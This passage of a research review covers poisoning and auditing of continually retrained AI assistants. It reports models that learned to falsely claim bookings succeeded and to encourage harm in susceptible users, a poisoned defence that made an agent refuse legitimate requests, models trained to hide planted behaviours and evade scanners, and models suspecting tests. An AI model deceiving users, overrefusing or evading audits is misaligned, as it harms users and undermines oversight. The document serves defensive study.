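Here N is the number of clean comparisons, w is the size of the reward weights that would produce the attacker's policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If λ and w are both 1 and N is 10,000, the limit is about 72,000. Doubling N almost exactly doubles the limit.

This is encouraging for defenders, but it is an upper limit, and a cheaper attack may exist. The researchers also proved a lower limit for DPO. Ignoring rounding and the attacker's margin for error, it is

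λd² ÷ 0.278 − N

where d is the distance between the model's starting weights and the ones the attacker wants. If λ is 1 and d is 10, the attacker needs at least 360 comparisons when there is no clean data. With 10,000 clean comparisons the formula gives a negative number, which is no limit at all. So the attacker may need a large poisoned set, but the proofs don't establish that it must be large.

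An attacker might also reverse labels that are already in the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) analysed this attack for a simple class of models trained with DPO. It showed that reversing a given comparison pushes the training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model's current weights. The trimming defence that Yang and colleagues later proposed can therefore rank comparisons by potential harm before training begins.

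To succeed, the attacker has to find a set of reversals whose pushes add up to the change they want. If the strongest push has size B, then K reversals can produce a total of at most

B × √(K + mK(K − 1))

where m measures how closely the two most similar pushes line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. Suppose B is 1 and the attacker needs a total push of 10. If all the pushes are at right angles, the attack takes at least 100 reversals. If m is 0.2, the minimum falls to 21, and if m is 1, it falls to 10. A dataset full of similar comparisons therefore offers less protection than a varied one.

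The total push the attacker needs depends on how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's policy. Adding honest comparisons on the relevant subject will usually increase the push needed, while adding unrelated ones will have little effect.

The team tested its two methods on comparisons from Reddit, looking for 7 labels to reverse out of 50 and 10 out of 401. In the smaller set, both methods found all seven. The resulting model almost matched the attacker's target, at a distance of 0.012, compared with 0.224 from the clean model. But the researchers had chosen the reversals first and defined the target as the model those reversals produced. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find a small set of reversals when one exists, but not that one exists for every goal.

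| | Hillel and colleagues | Nika and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's method | Votes on the model's own replies | Adds new comparisons | Reverses existing labels |
| Attacker's knowledge | What any user can see | Full knowledge of the data and training | Full knowledge of the data and training |
| Goal | One claim or habit | A complete policy | A complete policy known to be reachable |
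| Type of model | Language models with 7 billion parameters | Simple mathematical models | Simple mathematical models |
| Amount of poison | 100 examples among 10,000 ordinary ones | At most an amount proportional to the clean data | 7 labels in 50, or 10 in 401 |

These results are compatible because the attackers want different things. Changing everything a model does requires overcoming all the honest data, while changing its answers about one router requires overcoming only the honest votes about that router. Reversing other people's labels also requires access to the stored data, so that threat comes more from suppliers and insiders than from customers.

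### Users who reward harmful answers

A small group can also change a model without meaning to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist, tried to book tickets, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions.

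In each round, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations, gave a thumbs-up to the highest-rated sixteenth and a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated sixteenth, and trained the model on both groups. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking tests, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

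The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, so that only those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The conversations began with background details that hinted at whether the user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It treated susceptible users about as badly when they were rare as when they were common. In an online post about the study, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share, much as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris.

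The researchers tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tested five versions of the veto, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The vetoes sometimes helped but never solved the problem.

In the booking tests, the veto removed the lies about successful bookings but missed the attempts to talk users out of travelling. Training then favoured those attempts, which users would find harder to notice than the lies. In the therapy tests, the veto caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model learned to produce them anyway, and by the end the veto was rejecting almost every conversation. Suppose users rate a reply one point higher for each step up a ten-step scale of harm, and the veto removes everything above step 4. In the remaining conversations, replies at step 4 still score higher than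 those at step 3, and step 3 higher than step 2, so training can extend the pattern to step 8.

Adding examples of harmless behaviour rarely helped either, even when they made up most of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

The study is now old, and it used models with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic, but argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. OpenAI's flattering update and Composer's reward failures show that real feedback can teach models bad habits, but neither involved a model that singled out susceptible users. The veto results are the most useful for a defender. If the broadband company deletes replies that wrongly waive the fee but keeps rewarding vague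 hints that the fee might not apply, the assistant could still learn to waive it.

### How honest memories compete with false ones

An assistant with a large memory store usually reads only the few entries that best match the current question. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this search ranks entries by similarity, without checking whether they are trustworthy. Honest notes about other subjects therefore give no protection, even if there are ten thousand of them, because the assistant doesn't read them. Two honest notes on the right subject may be enough to protect it well.

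*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on an assistant that looks up hospital records. All users shared one memory, and the attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the assistant return one patient's records when asked about another. When the memory was otherwise empty, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six honest entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

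The honest entries protected the two models in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they often took the place of false ones, so the assistant read the false ones much less often. Llama still accepted the false entries nearly every time but followed the pattern of the honest ones. The experiment covered only one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the attack, and a more active attacker might have done better.

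A new patient would also have had none of those honest entries. As with votes, the attack is easiest where few people have contributed. The broadband company could write its own entries on sensitive subjects such as fees before it lets customers' conversations add any.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that this attack works only if the memory stores the same false content hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. That may be true of a full memory, but Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues needed only two attacking messages when the memory was empty.

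Judging each entry by its content has proved difficult. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried giving entries trust scores, and found that a poorly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or let subtle attacks through. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a false statement can earn a high score just by sounding confident. It recommends this rule instead:

trust = the lower of (trust in the source, trust in the content)

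If a web page has a source score of 0.2 and makes a confident claim that scores 0.95, an average would give 0.575, while this rule gives 0.2. The low score has to stay with the claim when the assistant summarises the page in its own notes, as with the source labels described earlier.

Companies can also make the assistant more selective about what it stores. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents that used the same language model, and attacks succeeded much less often against the more selective one. Filters that look for hidden commands failed against entries written as plausible facts or policies, since these contain no commands. None of these defences stops every attack. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack against eight of them, and it succeeded 41% to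 66% of the time.

### A defence that learned to refuse legitimate requests

Some security systems learn too, and an attacker can make them overreact. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied one such system, Self-Evolving Defense (SED). When an agent does something harmful, a language model acting as a judge identifies the harm, SED writes a rule to prevent it, and the agent consults that rule in later tasks. The experiment, published in November 2026, used a simulated version of Slack, the workplace chat service.

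The attack had four stages:

1. The agent read a message containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and obeyed it.
2. The judge correctly marked this as harmful.
3. SED wrote a rule that was too broad, treating changes to a channel's membership as dangerous in themselves.
4. The agent later refused when authorised users asked it to add or invite people.

Noor and Jiang gave the agent, which ran on a Nemotron model, five legitimate requests of this kind in each of ten runs. Without the attack, it completed all 50. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18, and every run included at least one refusal. It still completed every unrelated task, and SED still blocked the original trick in all 60 attempts. A company that tested its defence only against attacks would have missed the refusals of legitimate requests.

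More poisoned episodes didn't make the rule broader. As the agent handled more legitimate work, its success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed it in most trials. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did, so the attack didn't affect them. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also served as SED's judge and rule writer throughout the experiment, and it wrote the overly broad rules despite resisting the attack as an agent.

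SED could also make this mistake with no attacker involved. Its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted discussion for someone with permission to read it. SED could then write a rule against them. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

They also tried five more direct attacks, all of which failed. For example, flooding the memory with other rules didn't hide a useful one, and forged records of harmful actions didn't fool the judge in any of ten tests. The weakness was in how SED generalised from a real attack. Results that Noor and Jiang cite for a similar system, Membrane, fit this pattern. Poisoning 20% of its memory raised the success rate of attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

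### Testing new rules before they take effect

Noor and Jiang built a gate that checks each new rule before SED stores it. A language model writes eight legitimate requests similar to the harmful one, and the gate tests whether the rule would block them. It also flags any rule that forbids adding people or granting access regardless of who made the request. If a rule is too broad, SED has two chances to narrow it, and the new version must still catch the original attack.

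Tests run separately from the main experiment compared the gate with a simpler method, based on Membrane, in which SED is given one matching legitimate example while it writes the rule. In these tests, the poisoned Nemotron agent completed 52% of legitimate requests, compared with 36% in the main experiment. Chance could explain the difference.

| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
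|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no protection | 52% | 44% |
| With one matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 60% |
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |

The gate recovered three-quarters of the lost performance on Nemotron but less than a third on gpt-oss-120b, where the single example worked better. Neither method let any of the original attacks through. The gate's main practical advantage is that nobody has to supply the legitimate example by hand.

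Of the 25 rules that SED proposed in the Nemotron runs, 15 were already narrow enough, the gate fixed nine, and one stayed too broad. But half of those runs still included at least one refusal, and in some cases the agent refused requests from authorised users that the rule correctly allowed. A company that uses such a gate therefore needs to test the agent on legitimate requests after each new rule, because reading the rule won't show how the agent will apply it.

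## Whether audits catch what earlier checks missed

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, passed nearly every check the company had. OpenAI later published what each check had found, which makes the update a useful example of a failed audit.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small changes that engineers had tested separately. In reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards for answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that followed OpenAI's written rules for its models, and that users liked. In the April update, engineers added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledges that users can also favour answers that agree with them.

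The candidate model did well on most of the fixed tests, which measured maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to expose flattery. Some staff who tested the model by hand worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but it had not yet turned any of their work into a test that a release had to pass.

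OpenAI released the update because its test and trial results were good, even though some testers were uneasy. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't draw attention to the release. The new model flattered people, fed their anger and doubts, and urged impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI had to patch the model's instructions and then roll back the update.

The approval process had a design fault, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks that had helped train the model. Suppose flattery adds 5 points to users' approval of an answer, and the worse advice that comes with it takes away 2. Training on approval will favour the flattering model, and a trial that measures approval will show a gain of 3 points. A larger trial would show the same gain with a smaller margin of error.

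The trial also looked at side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but these too mainly show whether people like a model. To find out whether they are right to like it, a company needs a measure that training hasn't already pushed up. The broadband company could train on clicks but approve updates based on how often the assistant quotes the fee that later appears on the bill. It could also test for flattery by asking each question twice, once as a customer who believes the right fee and once as a customer who believes a wrong one, and counting how often the assistant's answer changes to match the customer's belief.

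OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. The new tests should catch flattery if it returns, but they are less likely to catch a fault that nobody has thought to test for. In April, the only warning of such a fault came from staff who felt uneasy.

### Where the goblins came from

A later audit was much better at finding a cause. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to measure its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin"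 by 52%.

This didn't seem especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and the investigators traced the habit in four steps:

1. They looked at which settings the affected users had chosen. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.
2. They used Codex to compare answers that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.
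3. They tracked the words over the course of training, with and without the instructions that switch on the Nerdy personality. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion either way, although only Nerdy answers could earn the reward.
4. They searched the example answers for fine-tuning GPT-5.5 and found many that contained goblins and gremlins.

The first step narrowed the search to the Nerdy personality, whose answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5). This didn't show whether training was the cause, because the personality's instructions were to use playful language anyway. The second step pointed to the reward, because it favoured the words in more of the datasets than the roughly half expected from a reward unrelated to them.

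The habit spread partly because the model wrote about goblins more often once it had been rewarded for doing so, and some of its answers then became examples for later fine-tuning, which taught the habit again. This kind of loop could amplify planted corruption, and here it seems to have operated in a live product without an attacker. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much from the reward alone, so the case doesn't show how strong the loop is.

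OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering took some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

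About four months passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality. A company that retrains weekly would release about 17 updates in that time, and each might learn from the previous one's outputs. Such a company should therefore stop reusing affected outputs as soon as it notices a strange habit, even before it finds the cause.

The investigators' problem was also easy to detect, because "goblin" is a rare word that anyone can count. If the broadband assistant started recommending one reseller slightly too often, each mention would look normal and customers would have nothing to complain about. The same four steps could trace the cause, but only after somebody suspected that reseller.

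### Hidden behaviours that researchers planted

Real incidents can't show how many faults audits miss, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Researchers therefore plant faults and have others look for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise with a model that had learned to exploit its rewards and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

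AuditBench uses 56 models and an AI auditor that can start afresh each time. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B in which the researchers planted one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour was a quiet preference for Russia's interests. Another was hiding messages in text, but only when the text appeared to be for training data, a fault that could spread to other models. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

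The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It questioned each target at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct. The table shows how often the auditor succeeded with different kinds of help.

| Help beyond ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
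| Records of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model writes the openings of answers for the target to finish | 51.6% |
| A second model helps to make the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Two of these tools made the auditor worse. With the Petri records, it asked the target about a third as many questions and often pursued topics the records had suggested, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made targets confess to faults they didn't have. The last three tools worked partly because the second model did the tedious job of trying many prompts. When the auditor itself had to write plain text for the target, it never used that tool in two-thirds of its audits.

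The way a model was trained affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report an average success rate across all the tools of 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group was trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. Conversations planted in a company's logs are also examples of behaviour, so the faults they produce may well be closer to the hard end of this range.

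Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rates suggest. If each audit had an independent 22.2% chance of success, five audits would have a 71% chance of finding the behaviour at least once. But an auditor tends to miss the same things each time. Without extra tools, one auditor identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. In one group of models, it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits, but in 15 of 16 when a second model supplied the beginnings of the answers. A developer with time for five audits should therefore use several different methods.

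A company auditing its own update would face a harder task in some ways. The AuditBench auditor knew there was a planted behaviour to find. All 56 models had one, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. A fault that arises from ordinary training may also be more diffuse and harder to spot than one that researchers planted. However, a stronger auditor would probably find more than this one did.

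### Auditing models that passed the data filters

When Draganov and colleagues audited models attacked with Phantom Transfer, which had got past their data filters, they also audited a clean model. They asked each model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged the models with a planted fondness for Ronald Reagan in every evaluation, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of evaluations.

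Repeated alarms from such a test could be strong evidence that a model was poisoned, although a single alarm is weak evidence. If the evaluations were independent, a clean model would set off ten alarms in a row about six times in a million. The broadband company could use this method if it first measured how often a model it trusted set off the alarm. Petri, by contrast, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores, and audits that supplied the start of an answer had mixed results.

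Direct questioning therefore caught an attack that filters with inside knowledge had missed. The questioning had a considerable advantage, though, because the researchers also measured the attack's success by asking models to name their favourite things. An auditor who didn't already suspect a planted preference might ask about something else. Draganov and colleagues also conclude that none of these audits reliably exposes a preference that depends on a trigger.

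### How well scanners find backdoors

Scanners are meant to find backdoor triggers without anyone having to guess them. In Microsoft's tests, its scanner found most of the backdoors that produce a fixed reply. The models with these backdoors varied in size, family and training method, but they all had the same trigger and the same hostile reply. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works across different models, but weaker evidence that it would find other backdoors.

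The scanner also did better on some model families than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected the backdoor in all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini but in only four of six copies of a small Qwen model. In the five models where the scanner failed, its scores were close to zero, so an auditor would have had no hint that anything was wrong. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

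The team tried a harder task on six more models, whose backdoor made them write insecure code. The scanner flagged five. In one of these, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The team also ran two rival scanners on some of its models, and both found fewer backdoors than expected from their designers' published results. Microsoft's scanner could likewise do worse when other people test it on backdoors they choose.

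A developer that retrains its own model has something that most buyers of a finished model lack, which is a complete set of earlier versions. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to use an earlier version to find out what training has added. The most successful subtracts the old weights from the new ones and looks for the directions in which each layer's output changed most. It then translates each direction into words. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is

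word scores = U × J × d

Here d is a direction of change in one layer, J estimates how a small change in that direction would affect the output of the final layer, and U converts the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. If training had made the model tend to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of some of the resulting lists.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one of the five in two ways, then made a stealthier variant of each of the six versions, for 12 tests. In 11 of them, a word that identified the backdoor appeared among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, though, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise it among lists from many layers. They therefore treat the score as a way to compare methods and don't claim to have built a complete detector.

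They also trained clean models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, trigger included, but with normal answers. A version of the method that searches for triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the clean models. It had detected a phrase the model had learned in training, whether or not the phrase was harmful. The broadband company would get such false alarms constantly, because legitimate updates teach the assistant new product names. Auditors would have to test whether each suspicious phrase changed the assistant's behaviour.

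An attacker who knows which method an audit uses can also evade it. The stealthier variants had learned to avoid the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts, which defeated methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity but had little effect on the best method that compares weights. Rearranging a model's internal units defeated weight comparison but not the others, because it makes a direct subtraction of the weights misleading without changing the model's behaviour. No single method withstood both tricks, so a developer would do better to run both kinds of comparison.

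Haselhorst and colleagues, who train a trusted model to copy the suspect's activity, report better resistance. When they trained a backdoored model to evade their method, they couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the method depends heavily on the test prompts. In the comparison of directions, prompts that triggered the eight backdoors scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, with the lowest score coming from a backdoor that required two conditions at once. An auditor has to hope that related prompts will also stand out, but for two of the eight backdoors, prompts that narrowly missed the trigger scored less than one standard deviation above normal.

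Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues took a known harmful action and searched for the circumstances that would set it off, such as a particular year. Their tools worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Given one case in which a test model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the probes would rank the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time, even without information about the trigger. But probes can't detect a backdoor this way until its trigger appears, so they are more useful for monitoring a live system than for approving an update.

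### Backdoors that survive clean training

Later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor that an audit misses. The strongest evidence for this is the October 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, in which a backdoor from pretraining survived clean training. The researchers measured the backdoor after each stage, again counting a success if any of 32 samples contained the attacker's command. In the largest model, a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's files had a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A rarer trigger that an attacker would have to insert was much weaker but also lasted, with rates of 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same stages.

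The backdoor rarely worked at the end of pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. It began to work after fine-tuning on clean data taught the model that format. A company that tested the pretrained model before building on it could therefore have found almost nothing, then activated the backdoor by fine-tuning on its own carefully checked data.

Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the poisoning at any stage. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the natural trigger, the attack's final success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Nobody has run the experiment on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

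Much smaller amounts of poison had a much weaker effect. With the rarer trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, 1/200 of the usual dose, the final model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single training run, and a run with a larger dose gave a lower rate. Backdoors also don't always last. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning data, clean preference training brought the attack's success rate close to zero. An auditor therefore can't assume whether a backdoor from an earlier stage is still active.

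This limits what a rollback can do. If the poison entered the broadband assistant in week 30, the company can restore the checkpoint from week 29 and discard the conversations that the faulty version influenced. If the poison came with the model the company bought, every checkpoint has the same backdoor. Even if the company restored the first checkpoint and retrained it on clean conversations, the backdoor might survive. The company would need to start again from a different model or try to remove the backdoor directly.

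Specialised techniques may remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, in which engineers disturb a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to resist. It improved removal in the models its developers tested, even when the trigger was unknown. But a company that doesn't know the trigger has no simple way to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

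Hu and colleagues have more confidence in checking what an agent does. Such checks can catch a harmful command regardless of what triggered the backdoor or which stage of training planted it. Companies can also limit agents' permissions, run them in isolation and require a person to approve risky operations. These measures would help much less against a biased recommendation, which involves no forbidden action.

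### Models that suspect a test

Audits also rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The 96% figure makes good results harder to interpret. It doesn't mean that 96% of the results were wrong, because a model can consider the possibility that it's being tested and still behave as it normally would. But suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one case in 100 when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a random 96% of the test prompts, only the other 4% can reveal the fault. An auditor would then need about 7,500 prompts, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of seeing at least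 one harmful answer. If the model recognised every test, no number of prompts would be enough.

In that extreme case, the fault is like a backdoor triggered by the absence of a test, although nobody has to have planted it. More realistic tests should help, because invented customers and overly convenient temptations could reveal that a conversation is a test. The broadband company would therefore do better to replay real conversations, much as OpenAI replays records of past work in Codex.

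Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which may include a suspicion that it is being tested. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If such suspicions stopped appearing in a model's reasoning, the model might no longer have them, or it might just not be writing them down.

### Training that improves only the test

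Developers tend to turn the faults they find into training examples, which can be a problem if the examples are too close to the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits.

AuditBench shows an extreme version of the same problem. Many of its models at first admitted their hidden behaviour when asked. The researchers collected those admissions and trained the models to give other answers. The models then confessed much less often, even when asked questions that weren't in the training, but they still showed the behaviour. A developer who tested for confessions and trained on every failure would have seen the score improve while the fault remained. Petrowitsch and colleagues built stealthier backdoors that were similarly harder to detect with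 scanners that look for traces on ordinary text.

A developer can reduce this risk by correcting the cause of a fault as well as its symptoms. OpenAI's instruction in Codex only suppressed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, whereas removing the reward that encouraged the habit should stop later models from learning it that way. Test questions kept secret from the training team also help. If scores rise on the questions the team can see but not on the secret ones, the assistant has probably learned to pass the tests without losing the fault.

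## What strict validation costs in speed

Auditing an update by several methods, with test questions the training team has never seen, takes longer than running one fixed test, and customers keep encountering the old version's faults in the meantime. A company has to stop checking at some point to release any improvement, but stopping earlier leaves more of the update's faults for customers to discover. A small calculation shows what the best stopping point depends on.

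### How long to check

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the broadband company has an update ready and can check it for v hours before release. Four quantities matter:

- s is the cost of each hour of delay.
- p is the probability that the update is harmful.
- L is the loss if the company releases a harmful update.
- t describes how slowly the checks work. After t hours, a harmful update still has a 37% chance of escaping, and after 2t hours a 14% chance.

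The expected cost of an update is

cost = s·v + p·L·exp(−v/t)

The first term is the cost of waiting, which rises steadily. The second is the expected harm, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because fewer harmful updates remain to be caught. The company should stop when a little more checking would cost as much as it saves. Checking costs s per hour and saves (pL/t)·exp(−v/t) per hour, and setting these equal gives

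v* = t · ln(pL ÷ (st))

If pL is less than st, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero.

Suppose losses are measured in hours of delay, so that s = 1, and let t = 4, p = 0.02 and L = 500. With no checks, the expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = 10. The best checking time is 4 × ln 2.5, or about 3.7 hours, which lowers the expected loss to about 7.7. Of that, 3.7 comes from delay and 4 from harmful updates that still get through. The checks catch only 60% of harmful updates, but catching more would add more loss from delay than it would prevent from harmful updates.

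The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the loss L, so each tenfold increase in L adds only about nine hours. A loss of 500,000 would justify about 31 hours of checking. Even then, a two-day review would be too long unless the checks worked more slowly.

| Change to the example | Best checking time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 hours | 7.7 |
| Faster rollback halves L | 0.9 hours | 4.9 |
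| No check can detect half of harmful updates | 0.9 hours | 9.9 |
| Checks work twice as fast (t = 2) | 3.2 hours | 5.2 |

Faster rollback partly replaces checking. A company that can undo a mistake cheaply can afford to let more mistakes through.

In the third row, the company should again stop checking after 0.9 hours, but for a very different reason. Here, half of harmful updates are assumed to contain backdoors whose triggers no tester will ever try. The expected harm from those is 5 however long the company checks, so checking for longer has less benefit. Even at 0.9 hours, the company's cost is only slightly lower than if it had not checked at all. Checking for 3.7 hours, as before, would bring the cost to 10.7, which is worse than releasing the update unchecked.

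Two companies could therefore both release updates after an hour of checks, one because it recovers well from bad updates and the other because its checks are nearly useless. The second company needs other protection, such as limits on what the assistant may do.

### What the calculation leaves out

Rollback can make an assistant polite again, but it can't undo a leak of customer records or restore a deleted project. If 250 of the 500 is irreversible harm, faster rollback can halve only the other 250, which leaves L at 375. The best checking time is then 2.5 hours instead of 0.9. Companies whose agents can take irreversible actions therefore have much less reason to rely on quick recovery.

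The formula also treats harmful updates as random events that occur at a fixed rate. An attacker who learns what the checks cover will try to plant something they don't, so the share of harmful updates that escape every check may grow over time. A company could gradually move from the first row of the table to the third even if its own practices stay the same.

Checks can also block good updates. If they wrongly stop 5% of these, and each false alarm takes 20 hours to resolve, false alarms add an average of about 1 hour per update. That cancels nearly half of the 2.3 hours that checking saved in the original example.

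The hardest number to estimate is p, the share of updates that are harmful. If none of the company's last 100 updates turned out to be harmful, p could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and the best checking time could be anything from zero to 5.3 hours. The company's records also leave out any harmful update that nobody noticed, so even a long clean history is weak evidence that p is low. Because p is so uncertain, the formula is more useful for deciding what to improve than for setting checking times.

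### Holding a model near its earlier state

A developer can also trade speed for safety by limiting how far each training update moves the model's weights. In continual learning, where a model trains on one batch of data after another, a common technique called regularisation penalises moving away from the previous weights. Its main purpose is to stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks, but it also limits how much damage one poisoned batch can do. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves what such penalties can and can't guarantee.

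Their central proof uses a model that learns a single number. With the penalty, each update produces a weighted average:

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × value in the new data

A stronger penalty means a larger c, between 0 and 1. Now suppose an attacker adds the same amount, D, to every batch. After many updates, the average error is

D + C × (starting error − D)

where C is all the values of c multiplied together. If C shrinks towards zero, the starting error disappears, but the model ends up wrong by D. If C doesn't shrink to zero, part of the starting error remains for ever, even if nobody attacks. The developer can change the penalty at every update and still can't escape both problems.

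For example, suppose the broadband company's model estimates how many days a line repair takes. In one case, the estimate starts correct and an attacker adds 10 days to every batch. In another, the data are honest but the estimate starts 10 days wrong because the company has just changed its repair contractor. The table shows the error after ten updates.

| Share of the old estimate kept each time | Error caused by the attack | Error left from the outdated estimate |
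|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.99 days | 0.01 days |
| 90% | 6.51 days | 3.49 days |
| 99% | 0.96 days | 9.04 days |

Each row adds up to 10. Each extra day of protection from the attacker means one less day of learning about the new contractor, because the penalty slows both changes equally. Hu and Duan point out that in such attacks the poison is statistically indistinguishable from a genuine change in the data. A fast system has the same difficulty telling dishonest feedback from drift.

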